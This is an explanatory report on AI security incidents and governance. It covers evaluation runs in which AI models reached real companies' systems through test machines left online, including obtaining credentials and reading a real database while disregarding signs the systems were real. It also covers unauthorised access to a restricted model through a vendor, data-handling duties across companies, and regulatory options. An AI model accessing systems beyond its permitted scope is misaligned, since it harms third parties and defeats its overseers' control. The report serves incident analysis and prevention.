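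Constantin (2026) noted in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. If the exemption covers such tests, it would leave a gap, because developers often test unreleased models without their usual safeguards.

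### Test machines that stayed online

The Anthropic incidents in the Commission's inquiry began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a security testing company that Anthropic had hired to supply simulated computer networks for its models to attack. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but some of Irregular's machines did have it, and the models reached real companies' systems.

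After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three victims. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

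OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, but Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, while Stanciuc describes both companies' agents as having broken out. The difference matters for dividing responsibility because either company could have found an open connection with a simple test.

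Before the runs began, an engineer at either company could have logged in to a test machine and tried to open an outside website, but neither company made that test. Anthropic also says that live monitoring, or a more thorough reading of the transcripts and network logs, could have revealed the problem sooner. The instructions to the models also did not specify which systems were off limits.

Testing the connection would have worked far better than spot-checking runs afterwards, because the fault was in the machines' settings and did not depend on what a model did. Only about one run in 23,500 led to an incident, so someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six incidents. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

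Irregular also missed that the imaginary company in one test had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to human oversight, adds that the website was not widely known, and proposes checking names again before each run because people keep registering new ones. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says these explanations point to different causes. Repeated checks would help if somebody had registered the name after Irregular designed the test, but not if Irregular's first search was careless.

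Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday. The two organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. If the stolen rows included Europeans' personal data, the company that held them would probably have had 72 hours from Anthropic's message to notify a regulator, even though the intrusion was months old.

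In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's review, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no others as severe. Because the models had disregarded signs that the systems were real, Anthropic also withdrew its early view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. METR has an initial eight weeks for an independent investigation, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

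Two other Irregular customers, OpenAI and Meta, each said that one of their models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked an outside company. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were, and says that the disclosures "are not materially separate incidents" because they share a cause. Companies whose systems the models entered may disagree. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of its repairs. The UK AI Security Institute was more open about unauthorised activity in its own tests. According to The Record, it gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

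Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. Test machines should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should confirm this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also check that each task can be solved, because a model that cannot finish a task may look for a way around it. Instructions should list what the model may not do, and a live monitor should end any run that breaks those limits. Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own tests.

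Irregular reasonably objects to banning internet access altogether, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted area. Both companies would then have to record who opened the connection, which addresses it can reach and who is monitoring it.

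The incidents also show that different kinds of responsibility can fall to different parties. Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic chose the evaluator and ran its models without their usual safeguards, and it says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That does not settle who would have to pay the victims. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators, or whether any victim was considering legal action.

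### Mythos Preview in a vendor's environment

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through a vendor. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but limited access to about 50 organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic has confirmed only part of this account, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

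The other details come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed person and documents. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they could use the model but weaker evidence of how they got in.

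The group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly guessed its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group knew the pattern from the Mercor breach. An address alone should not open a restricted model, so the contractor's existing access probably mattered more than the guess. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights or used the model for attacks.

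If the reports are right, the vendor gave someone access to more than their job required, or didn't notice how they used it. Anthropic could also have limited the damage. The model had only about 50 approved customers, so Anthropic could have listed their accounts and set an alert for requests from any other account, which could have gone off on the first day. David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have obtained the model, but offered no evidence.

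### One dataset in three companies' hands

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 200,000 support conversations from its own app. It stores them with a cloud provider and hires a contractor to label them. The developer is the controller, and the cloud provider and contractor are processors. They could divide the work as follows.

| Step | Sets access | Verifies access | Detects misuse | Notifies | Deletes |
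|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the conversations | Developer's data custodian | Developer's security team, by trying to open files from an outside account | Developer, from its access logs; provider, in its own systems | Provider tells developer; developer tells regulator and, if the risk to them is high, users | Developer removes files and old versions; provider clears its disks |
| Sending a copy to the contractor | Custodian approves the fields and recipients | Developer tests that the link opens only that copy and expires | Developer, from downloads by unexpected accounts | Whichever company notices tells the other | Developer removes the transfer copy |
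| Labelling | Contractor, within limits that the custodian sets | Developer, by comparing accounts with the staff list each month | Contractor, from records of who opened what | Contractor tells developer within 24 hours | Contractor, after each batch |
| Training | Custodian approves the job; platform team applies the permissions | Developer's security team | Developer's ML and security teams | Developer | Platform team removes working copies and unneeded checkpoints |
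| Ending the project | Custodian withdraws all access | Developer's security team tries the old accounts and links | Developer, from attempts to use cancelled keys | Contractor reports any copy it finds later | Custodian collects written confirmation from each company |

Suppose a thief takes over a labeller's account, and the contractor discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the contract requires notice within 24 hours, the developer knows by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and has until 9 a.m. on Friday to tell the regulator. Without that clause, the contractor might investigate for two weeks before telling the developer. EU data protection authorities generally treat a controller as aware once its processor has told it, so the developer would not have missed its deadline. But the developer's users would have gone two weeks without a warning, and the contractor may have broken its own duty to report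 without undue delay.

The contractor's records determine how many people the developer has to worry about. If they show that the thief used the account to open 900 conversations, the developer can concentrate on the users in those conversations. Without such records, the developer has to assume that the thief read everything the account could reach.

The custodian can reduce that number in advance. If the developer sends 5,000 conversations a week and the contractor deletes each batch before the next arrives, a thief who gets in can take at most 2.5% of the dataset at once. The work then takes 40 weeks, and labellers can't go back to compare early conversations with later ones. The developer can also remove names and account numbers before sending anything, which has smaller drawbacks.

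Deletion is the hardest step to verify. A labeller may have pasted conversations into a spreadsheet, and the contractor's backups may keep them for months. The developer can check that old links and accounts no longer work, but it has to rely on the contractor's word that the data is gone from laptops and backups. Deleting the dataset also doesn't remove anything the trained model has memorised, so a user who wants their data deleted may also need to know whether the model retains any of it.

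### What a vendor contract can do

A useful contract states each cell of such a table as a promise that someone can check. For example, a developer can check "The vendor will require hardware login keys, keep access records for a year and hand them over within two days of an incident" much more easily than "The vendor will use appropriate security." For test environments, the contract should specify who confirms that the machines are offline, when they do so, and where they record the result. Such a clause might have exposed Anthropic and Irregular's misunderstanding before the first run.

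The contract also needs to cover the vendor's suppliers, since the intruder at Mercor got in through a software package. A developer cannot inspect every supplier, but it can require the vendor to list those that will hold its data, pass the same duties on to them and ask before adding another.

Vendors often limit what they will pay after a breach, for example to one year's fees. If a developer pays a contractor $500,000 a year and a breach costs the developer $5 million, such a limit leaves the developer with $4.5 million of the loss. The limit binds only the two companies, so regulators can still fine either of them. A higher limit may not help if the contractor is too small to pay. Developers with sensitive data are often better off keeping it on their own systems and having the contractor's staff log in, although they then have to manage hundreds of outside accounts.

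### Whether governments should help

Contracts and fines work poorly against a foreign intelligence service, which no developer can sue or outspend. Governments have intelligence about such attackers and vetting powers that companies lack. They also have a reason to use both, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people other than its developer.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), RAND researchers drew on seven US security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to compare four approaches to securing AI. The strongest would need a new law from Congress. A government body would set standards for high-risk developers, inspect them, try to break into their systems and suspend those that failed. The researchers think only this approach could set and enforce defences against hostile states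 across the industry, but it would cost companies the most.

Alternatively, the government could require good security only from developers that sell to it. Developers could avoid the rules by giving up federal customers, and might do so if the rules were very strict. An industry body could certify its members instead, which would suit the way companies work but might lead to lenient standards. Under the last approach, cooperation is voluntary, and officials share intelligence, vet staff and offer test attacks to companies that want them. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to place no burden on developers and to improve security the least.

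Critics of binding rules worry that small companies could not afford to comply, and that the rules would slow American developers and cause them to lose ground to foreign rivals. Standards can also go out of date while companies keep spending money to meet them. These objections are strongest against rules that cover everyone, and the law could exempt start-ups that only adapt public models.

The objection that a government has its own interests is harder to answer. Officials who test a company's defences learn its weaknesses, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep one for its own use. The government may also be the company's customer or its opponent. In April 2026 Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, while some officials argued that the company could not control access to its own tools. A developer in that position has reason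 to hesitate before letting government testers in. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the testing to a civilian body, requiring testers to report every flaw to the company, and barring other agencies from using the results.

Voluntary help with intelligence, vetting and testing is easy to justify now because it is inexpensive and companies can refuse it. The case for binding standards depends on how much a stolen model could harm people outside the company. If that harm could be catastrophic, it makes little sense to let each developer decide how well to guard against it. Binding standards would need inspections and penalties, since RAND found that security gaps were more frequent in schemes where either was weak.
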